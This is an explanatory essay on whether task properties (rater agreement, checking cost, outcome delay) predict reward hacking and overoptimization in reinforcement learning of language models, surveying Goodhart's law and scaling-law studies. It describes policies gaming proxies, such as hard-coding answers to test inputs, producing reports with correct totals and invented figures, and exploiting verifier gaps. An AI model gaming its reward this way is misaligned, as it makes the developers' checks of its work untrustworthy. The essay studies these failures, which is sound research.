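# Do rater agreement, checking cost and outcome delay predict reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

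## What the three measures are and what they would have to predict

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, produces outputs, a scoring process gives each output a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to train large language models that have already learned from text to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write working programs.

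The reward used in training is nearly always a stand-in for what the developer wants, such as a faithful summary or a correct program. Judging every output properly would take too long, so a quicker process supplies the score. The score that training maximizes is the proxy reward. The gold reward is the best available measure of what the developer wanted, and researchers use it only to see how training went. A policy can earn a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. For example, if the tests for a program cover only three inputs, a policy can earn full marks with a program that recognizes those inputs and prints the expected answers. Reward hacking is earning proxy reward through behavior that does not do the intended task.

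Three measures might predict which tasks will lead to reward hacking: rater agreement (how often independent raters give the same verdict), the cost ratio (the cost of checking an output divided by the cost of producing it) and the resolution delay (the time between an output and the outcome that shows whether it was good). Each is a verifiability index, a measure of how checkable a task is, and a developer can estimate all three before training. But they describe only the task, and reward hacking also depends on the reward, the model and the amount of optimization, so it is not obvious that they predict it.

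### Training on a proxy reward

Proxy rewards for language models come mostly from reward models or from verifiers. To build a reward model, developers show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a separate model on many such comparisons to score individual responses. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is a response's underlying quality. This probability is 50% when the responses are equally good and about 73% when A is better by one unit. The trained reward model then scores the policy's outputs in place of the raters.

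A verifier accepts or rejects an output. It may be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a suite of tests, or another language model acting as judge. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function V that takes a query and an output and returns 0 or 1. V replaces an ideal verifier V* that is impractical or impossible to run. In the common algorithms, the policy produces a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's learning signal is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the signal is +1.73 for each accepted answer and −0.58 for each rejected one. If all eight get the same verdict, there is no signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of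 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that this procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

Best-of-n selection also optimizes against a proxy, but without training the policy. The model produces n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Selection gets stronger as n grows, from none at n = 1 to severe at n = 1,000.

Researchers measure how far optimization has gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. It is the average, over outputs of the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original one. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 0.2 for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman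 and Hilton, 2022) plots gold reward against this measure, and much later work copies its design.

### One task for each measure

Rater agreement needs a correction for chance, because two raters who each accept 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa makes this correction. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), raters reviewed records of a software agent operating a computer on a user's behalf. Before seeing any automatic score, they reached a kappa of 0.57 on whether the agent met the goal, but only 0.45 or 0.36 on whether its steps were reasonable, depending on how the analysis turned their ratings into verdicts. Even this one task therefore has no single agreement figure,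 and someone has to decide what the raters are judging.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work products from 44 occupations, gives unusually concrete figures for the cost ratio in professional office work. It estimates that an expert needs 404 minutes, worth $361, to do an average task in its public set, and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's attempt. Review therefore costs about a quarter as much as having a human do the task. GPT-5 produced its attempts for under a dollar each, about 474 times more cheaply than the expert, so reviewing an attempt costs more than a hundred times as much as producing it. This second ratio is probably the relevant one for training, because there the model produces the work.

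The cost ratio also depends on the aids prepared for checking, so it describes a task together with those aids. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do the same for code.

Wei's extreme example of resolution delay is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test for benefits to the general population. A Sudoku solution can be checked immediately. Delay can also add to the cost of checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a falling cost to automate, while human time and slow feedback keep the cost to verify from falling as well. This is an economic model, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to expect delay and checking cost to overlap across real tasks.

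Each measure needs its own test, because the little evidence on how much different notions of checkability overlap does not favor treating them as one thing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares 28 tasks by how much of people's shared preference someone can put into words and how much of it a check can capture. The rank correlation between the two shares is 0.63, but part of that is built in, since the checkable share cannot exceed the statable one. When the checkable share is instead measured as a fraction of the statable share, the correlation drops to 0.23, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few tasks.

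### From agreement to an error rate

People often read an agreement rate as if it were an accuracy, so that raters who agree 75% of the time must be wrong 25% of the time. That does not follow. Suppose that every output has a correct verdict, that there are only two possible verdicts, and that each rater errs independently at rate e. Two raters agree when both are right, with probability (1−e)², or when both are wrong, with probability e². Agreement is therefore

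a = (1−e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1−e).

Solving for the error rate below one half gives e = (1 − √(2a−1))/2, so agreement of 75% implies an error rate of about 15%. An error rate of 25% implies agreement of 62.5%. If accepted and rejected outputs are equally common, kappa equals (1−2e)².

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites 60–75% agreement among human annotators and says that annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. It simulates this by flipping 25% of the labels. But two raters whose labels were each independently flipped at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of the cited range. The experiment is still a fair test of heavy noise, but it doesn't simulate 25% disagreement.

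The formula holds only if the error rate is the same on every item, which is unlikely because raters err more on close calls. If raters are always right on half of the items and guess at random on the other half, they agree 75% of the time and have an average error rate of 25%. So 75% agreement is compatible with any average error rate from 15% to 25%, even when errors are independent and raters do no worse than chance on any item. If raters share errors, they can agree often and still be inaccurate. The formula also doesn't fit some scores. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts, but they let experts declare ties and count a tie against a win as half an agreement.

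### What there is to predict

"Training went wrong" covers several things, and an index might predict one without predicting another.

| Outcome | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn | Stays roughly flat | Stays near its starting level |
| Slowed learning | Rises late | Reaches about the usual final level, but later |
| Plateau | Often reaches its maximum | Stops rising below the level it could attain |
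| Collapse | May rise or fall | Falls during training |
| Overoptimization | Keeps rising | Falls as optimization continues |

Egashira and colleagues use "delay" to mean slowed learning, which is unrelated to resolution delay. A model can learn slowly even on a task that returns verdicts in milliseconds. Overoptimization is the form of collapse in which the proxy reward keeps rising, so the training score alone suggests success. Failure to learn is easy to confuse with collapse. When an experimenter flips half of all verdicts at random, the reward contains no information about quality, and Gupta and Joshi argue that one reported collapse at that noise level was a failure to learn.

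Reward hacking is a behavior that can produce more than one of these curves, so it has no row of its own. If a verifier accepts answers that are merely close to the correct one, nearly every answer soon earns full reward. Little signal then remains, and the policy plateaus without getting worse. A policy that finds a trick that interferes with the real task can instead drive the gold reward down.

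### Hard to train on, or hacked when trained on

People discussing checkable tasks often conflate two claims. The first is that it is hard to train a model to do well on tasks that are difficult to check. The second is that a policy trained on such tasks hacks its reward more than it would on tasks that are easier to check.

The clearest statement of the trainability claim is what Wei calls the verifier's law. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

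- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The check's result correlates tightly with the solution's quality.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem by degree, beyond sorting right from wrong.

Rater agreement corresponds to the condition about what counts as good. The cost ratio and the resolution delay mostly correspond to the requirements of speed and scale. None of the three measures captures the requirement of tight correlation with quality, which turns out to be the important omission.

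Wei argues for the law mainly on the grounds that fast, plentiful, informative checks let a model learn more, because it can take many training steps and get a strong signal from each. As evidence, he notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. He also observes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. If hard-to-check benchmarks are rare, we can infer little from their absence among the solved ones. The mechanism is still plausible, and the argument about hacking doesn't require it to be false.

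The hacking claim does not follow from it. Wei starts from the premise that AI can optimize virtually anything people can measure, but training optimizes the measurement itself. If the measurement has a gap, fast and cheap checking lets the policy search for that gap as efficiently as it searches for real solutions. Egashira and colleagues experimented with adding and subtracting decimal numbers, a task any calculator can check. They kept the task fixed and planted different errors in the verifier. Depending on the error, training was only slow, got stuck at a plateau, or collapsed. The initial error rate did not determine which of these happened, and no index of the task could have predicted it, because the task was the same each time.

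Exact checks protect against hacking only in a narrow sense. A proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and that statement may not express the intended problem. Some researchers do treat exact checks as protection, and Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey for the claim that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

A defender of the law could fairly answer that such a check fails Wei's fourth condition, because its result is not tightly correlated with quality. But this answer limits how well the law can predict hacking. If the correlation has to hold for every output that training might eventually produce, the condition already includes the assumption that no hacking occurs, and nobody can confirm it before training. If it has to hold only for the outputs available beforehand, we can measure it before training, but hacking could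 still occur.

A separate, reasonable argument links the three measures to reward hacking. Low agreement puts errors into the labels, expensive checks give developers a reason to use cheaper substitutes, and long delays lead them to reward early signs of success instead of success itself. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, suggests a risk of reward hacking in all three cases.

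### A version that could be false

G(k) is the gold reward on a task after an amount k of optimization, in units of its standard deviation under the starting policy, so that tasks with different scales are comparable. If optimization stops at K, the loss of gold reward is the highest value G reached up to that point, minus G(K). The hypothesis is that ranking tasks by an index before training, from least to most checkable, will also order them from largest to smallest loss at equal K. A rank correlation near zero between the predicted and actual orders would count against the hypothesis, and a clearly negative one would refute it.

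Loss differs from shortfall, which is the gap between the highest gold reward reached and the attainable level. Suppose the attainable level is 2 on each of two tasks. On the first, gold reward climbs to 0.4 and stays there, so the shortfall is 1.6 and there is no loss. On the second, it climbs to 1.5 and then falls to 0.9, so the shortfall is only 0.5 but the loss is 0.6. The first task is worse under the trainability claim, which is about shortfall, and the second is worse under the hacking claim, which is about loss. Loss doesn't capture hacking in which gold reward levels off without falling, so a test should also record how far the proxy reward has diverged from the gold reward.

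"Equal optimization" also has to be measured the same way on every task. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to produce similar effects on the gold reward, and they warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization between methods. Ranking some tasks by best-of-n results and others by reinforcement learning results would therefore mix two scales. Using best-of-n with the same n on every task avoids this.

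The amount of preference data has to match too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive and test a law in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds what the data can support, further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Two tasks with identical agreement, cost and delay could therefore show different losses because one team collected 600 comparisons and the other 300,000.

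## What Goodhart's law implies for each measure

Goodhart's law covers several ways for a proxy reward to fail, and only some of them make the gold reward fall as optimization continues. Whether rater agreement, checking cost or resolution delay should predict a fall depends on which kind of failure each one leads to. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds but does not discuss the three measures, so the links drawn here are inferences from its definitions, not published results.

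### Four forms of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four forms, each with a different cause.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting the outputs with the highest proxy scores also selects for noise that raised those scores, so the outputs' true quality is predictably lower than their scores suggest. This happens with every imperfect measure. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3". The post describes this as the most benign form, because the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice in expectation. *Some Comments on “Goodhart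 Taxonomy”* objects that the original law does not seem to have been about this form.

The extremal form arises when optimization reaches outputs unlike those on which people observed the relationship. For example, the tallest person on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a proxy that was a simplification and worked only on ordinary cases from a relationship that itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply.

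Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching anything. Adversarial failure occurs when another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. The usual story is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras.

### Linking the measures to the forms

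Low rater agreement is mainly a sign of regressional error. If two raters judge the same output differently by chance, their labels contain noise unrelated to the output, as in the regressional model. High agreement does not rule out the other forms, because raters who share a mistaken preference agree with each other. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of these forms. Longer answers may be better only up to some length, which leads to an extremal failure if the reward model has learned that longer is always better. Or length may accompany quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer raises its score without improving it. In both cases, agreement would be high if all the raters liked long answers.

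When the cost ratio is high, the obvious cheaper option is to check only part of each output. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a review of professional work costs $86, so full reviews of 100,000 attempts would cost $8.6 million. A developer might instead check that a financial report has the right sections and that its totals add up, without tracing any figure to its source. Correct totals may be a good sign of correct figures in the starting policy's reports, but training can then produce reports with correct totals and invented figures, which is an extremal failure.

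The failure is also adversarial if the policy counts as an agent. Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect fits reasonably well, because in it an agent responds to an incentive by changing something that the person who set the incentive did not observe. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they thought their 2022 models were too weak to do that. For predicting reward hacking, this classification matters less than what the check misses.

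This link is weak because a high checking cost does not force a developer to use partial checks. The developer could instead review a random sample in full and train a reward model on the results. This avoids deliberately omitting part of the check, but a reward model trained on few examples may generalize badly, and Manheim and Garrabrant name insufficient observations as one cause of extremal failure. The cost ratio therefore predicts how tempted a developer will be to use partial checks, but the error depends on how the developer responds.

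When an outcome takes a long time to observe, as in Wei's example of a new diet, a developer might reward an early substitute such as weight loss after two weeks. In ordinary diets, early weight loss partly reflects fat loss, which may be related to later health. A policy rewarded for two-week weight loss could recommend a diet that mostly causes water loss. The two-week figure would improve without the later health benefit, which is a causal Goodhart failure.

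According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal failure occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy, but not when they select cases where it is already high. If that carries over, early substitutes for delayed outcomes should do more harm in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. Comparing tasks by best-of-n might then understate the harm from delay.

### Noise alone does not cause a downturn

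Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds independent normal noise of the same variance. The proxy then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the output with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an average score of about 3.55. Quality and noise contribute equally to that average, so the output's expected true quality is half of it, about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the proxy had no noise.

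| Outputs to choose from | Expected quality, no noise | Expected quality, equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 |

Noise removes 29% of the gain in every row, but quality never falls as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues derive the general formula for quality and noise that are independent and normal with mean zero. The expected gold reward at a given proxy score is the score multiplied by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). More noise makes this fraction smaller but cannot make it negative. The gold reward in their experiments eventually fell, so they conclude that something other than this kind of noise must have contributed.

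The example also shows that agreement is only loosely related to the damage. If two raters each see true quality plus their own noise, they will prefer the same one of two outputs two-thirds of the time, which is within the range that Coste and colleagues cite for human annotators. If all raters instead have the same noise, because they share the same irrelevant tastes, they agree every time, but the output they score highest out of 100 still has an expected quality of 1.77. Averaging ten raters raises this figure to 2.39 if their noise is independent and leaves it unchanged if their noise is shared. The task with 67% agreement can therefore give a better result than the task with full agreement.

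Correlated noise does not by itself change the picture. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error depend on true quality while keeping both normal. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected quality of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

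m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between quality and the proxy. If the two are positively correlated before selection, stronger selection keeps raising quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error does, which guarantees a positive correlation. They also prove that the correlation among the selected outputs shrinks toward zero even while quality rises. They call this case benign, so a weak correlation among top-scoring outputs is not in itself evidence of overoptimization.

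### Rare, very large errors

A downturn can occur when very large errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is not. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how heavy-tailed error affects a common safeguard.

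The safeguard is the KL penalty. Training maximizes the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a policy close to its starting point will stay among outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, because for any target, some policy has an average proxy reward above that target and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

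Such a policy almost always behaves like the starting policy, but very rarely produces an output with an enormous error in its favor. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15. One that produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.002. The divergence shrinks because the logarithm in its formula grows more slowly than the errors do. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, the same as for choosing the best of 60,000 outputs.

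If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can gain almost no quality. The proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the gold reward stays at the starting level. This part of the result does not require error and quality to be independent, but it proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are one family of high-scoring policies among others and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

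Another of their theorems covers selection without a KL penalty. Its conditions are:

- Error and true quality are independent.
- True quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed.
- The tail of true quality is lighter than the tail of the error by a sufficient margin.

Under these conditions, as the proxy threshold for accepting outputs keeps rising, the expected quality of the accepted outputs returns to the starting average, because an extreme score almost certainly comes from an extreme error. At moderate thresholds expected quality is above that average, so the gold reward rises and then falls back. It cannot fall below the starting level, because when error is independent of quality, a higher score never implies below-average quality.

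The error here is independent noise, so the failure is regressional. Regressional failure is benign only when extreme errors are rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when error and quality are both light-tailed and independent. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then lets the gold reward grow without limit. They show with an example that this result requires independence. In the example, true quality is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for outputs of quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error has no heavy tail, and it averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased.

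In this example, the calculated average quality of outputs above the proxy threshold rises to about 0.74 at a threshold near 1, then falls to about 0.32 at a threshold near 4. At very high thresholds it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre outputs that need the least luck to pass are those with quality near 1. Their point still holds, since average quality stays bounded with either limit. Independent normal error with the same overall variance, about 2.7, would cause no fall. The fall occurs because the large errors are on mediocre outputs, as happens when raters recognize excellent and terrible work but judge ordinary work erratically.

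Dependence between error and quality can also reverse the effect of tail thickness. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest heavy-tailed errors fall on the worst outputs. Strong selection then drives expected quality to its minimum, and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. So even a perfect measure of tail thickness would not rank tasks by how badly they degrade.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They examined the scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a small gain for that much divergence.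 The search covered only a tiny part of the possible outputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the downturn in Gao and colleagues' fitted curves. Kwa and colleagues attribute the downturn to dependence between error and quality. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, which is one way such dependence can arise. In pass/fail verification, the reward and its error are both bounded, so the heavy-tail theorem does not apply. The danger there is that the policy can easily produce wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

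### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise expected proxy reward while lowering expected gold reward. They prove that when policies may choose actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the gold reward does and those that give every policy the same reward, which are useless for training.

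Their example of a cleaning robot shows why this condition is so strict. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must follow a fixed plan, this proxy is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on the proxy leaves fewer rooms clean. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else has an expected proxy reward of 0.6 and cleans 0.6 rooms on average. One that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen always has a lower expected proxy reward, 0.5, but cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Language models can also choose at random, because they sample their outputs.

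Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies, as long as the policies do not all behave alike. Ordinary training is not confined to such a list because it adjusts probabilities continuously.

Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable in this sense, so hackability barely varies between tasks and no index could predict it. The definition also counts pairs of policies that would never arise in training. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. An index would instead need to predict how soon and how badly optimization goes wrong.

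### Proxies that work near the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behavior they have in mind. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the gold reward, across the situations and actions of a base policy, is some positive number r. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy ends up with a lower gold reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. The definition does not count a fall in gold reward that stops above the base policy's level, so it would miss cases where independent heavy-tailed error makes gold reward rise and then return to average.

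Their traffic simulation illustrates the definition. A few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers, and the goal is to reduce total commuting time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes in normal driving. The optimized policy used the autonomous cars to block highway on-ramps. This raised the average speed because highway traffic moved faster, even though the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the proxy's flaw didn't show up in normal driving.

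Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the gold reward improves. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in gold reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old probability, averaged under the new policy, minus one. It lacks the logarithm used in KL divergence, so it grows much faster when a policy favors outcomes that were originally rare. A stronger correlation lets the policy move further before the guarantee no longer applies.

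In the earlier example with normally distributed noise, the correlation between quality and proxy is 0.71. For best-of-n selection, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, and the bound guarantees an improvement only up to n = 12. A correlation of 0.9 would extend the guarantee past n = 50. At n = 100 and a correlation of 0.71, the bound is far below zero, although the actual gain is 1.77. The bound has to hold for every joint distribution with that correlation, including ones in which the proxy fails just beyond the ordinary outputs, so it stops guaranteeing an improvement long before normally distributed noise would do any harm.

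Rater agreement is relevant to the bound because independent rater noise lowers both agreement and r. Errors that raters share also lower r, but they don't lower agreement. For a pass/fail verifier, the quantity comparable to r is Youden's J, the share of good outputs it accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. In each, the proxy was positively correlated with the gold reward under the base policy, yet unrestricted optimization lowered the gold reward below the base policy's level. In the language-model setting, where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, unrestricted optimization lowered it from 16.4 to 9.2. With the usual KL penalty it rose to 16.8, and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.9, each at its best setting. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a KL penalty on individual actions failed to improve on the base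 policy, because small changes in dose added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in how often the policy reached each situation and action did improve on it. How far a policy can safely move from the base policy thus depends on the kind of restriction as well as on the proxy.

### Whether the measures capture the decisive properties

The theorems make different properties decisive, and at most one of the three measures bears on any of them.

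| Result | Property that decides the outcome | Does a measure capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent noise (Gao and colleagues) | Amount of noise, which reduces the gain but causes no fall | Agreement does, if raters err independently |
| Heavy-tailed or dependent error (Kwa and colleagues) | How often extreme errors occur, and on which outputs | No |
| Unhackability (Skalse and colleagues) | Whether the proxy ever ranks two policies the wrong way round | No, and almost every imperfect proxy does |
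| Correlated proxies (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Correlation under the starting policy, and distance moved from it | Agreement captures part of the correlation |

None of these theorems includes checking cost or outcome delay, because each takes the proxy as given. Cost and delay can matter only by influencing which proxy a developer chooses, so two tasks with the same cost and delay can have proxies with entirely different errors.

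Rater agreement has a different limitation, which is that researchers usually measure it on ordinary outputs, where extreme errors are rare. A sample of 1,000 contains on average one output from the top 0.1% of proxy scores, but under strong optimization, most outputs may come from that region or beyond. Measuring agreement more precisely on the same kind of sample would not help. A developer would learn more by getting gold judgments of the highest-scoring outputs and checking whether quality still rises with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for similar empirical research into which categories of task have heavy-tailed errors.

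## Overoptimization when the labels contain no disagreement

Overoptimization can occur even when the labels are perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a fixed reward model that always prefers the response it scores higher, mainly to avoid the cost of human labels. The gold reward still rose and then fell. If rater disagreement were the main cause of overoptimization, consistent labels should have prevented that fall.

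### The gold-model experiment

With human raters, tracking the gold reward would mean paying people to judge new outputs at every stage of optimization. A gold model, which is a large reward model whose scores count as the gold reward by definition, makes those judgments almost free. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose a gold model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built to predict human preferences for InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models.
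2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The response with the higher score always became the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all of them were smaller than the gold model.
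4. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both scores. They used best-of-n selection with n up to 60,000, and separately a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization.

They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold score to a standard deviation of one.

The rise and fall is clear in averages over many prompts, but scores on single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top response out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top response out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge,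 which is the right answer, so its scores can be wrong about the riddle and are only a fixed standard for the experiment.

### The shape of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The coefficient a governs the initial gain and b governs how quickly the losses build up. Each method has its own fitted values.

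Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4.

| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses gives a lower gold score here than choosing from 150, or even from 10. Halving b would double the highest gold score, but reaching that score would require choosing from about 24 million responses.

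The reinforcement learning curve bends down more slowly. With the same two numbers, it would peak at d = e³, or about 20, and return to zero at about 55. This comparison applies only to the formulas, because the fitted coefficients differ between the methods. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

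They found both formulas by trying several on their data, which makes a good fit less impressive. The best-of-n formula has better support because they chose it when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The values of d for best-of-n may be somewhat too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the usual expression, log n − (n−1)/n, is an upper bound on the KL divergence and not always its exact value. If a model always gave the same response, choosing the best of 100 would give a KL divergence of zero, but the expression would give 3.6. The error should be small for long, varied responses, which rarely repeat exactly.

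Gao and colleagues also connect the coefficients to the forms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If it rose by 1.5 per unit of d while a was 1, a third of the apparent gain would be missing from the start, as happens when a proxy contains independent noise. They interpret this difference in slope as regressional failure and attribute b mostly to extremal failure. No experiment isolates the two, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, the regressional part must come from what the proxy failed to learn rather than from the raters, since the labels had no noise.

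### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, *a* could be held constant across proxy sizes, and only *b* changed. The curves are regular enough to predict the highest gold score for a proxy of a given size.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training longer on the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons did much better. The threshold was about the same at every model size, but some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this, so Gao and colleagues caution that larger models may need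 less data.

They did not find a clean formula for the effect of data, but the square-root law of Aouad and colleagues provides one. Aouad's team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This peak followed the law closely as the number of comparisons, M, increased. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly. The peak therefore rises slowly with more data. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

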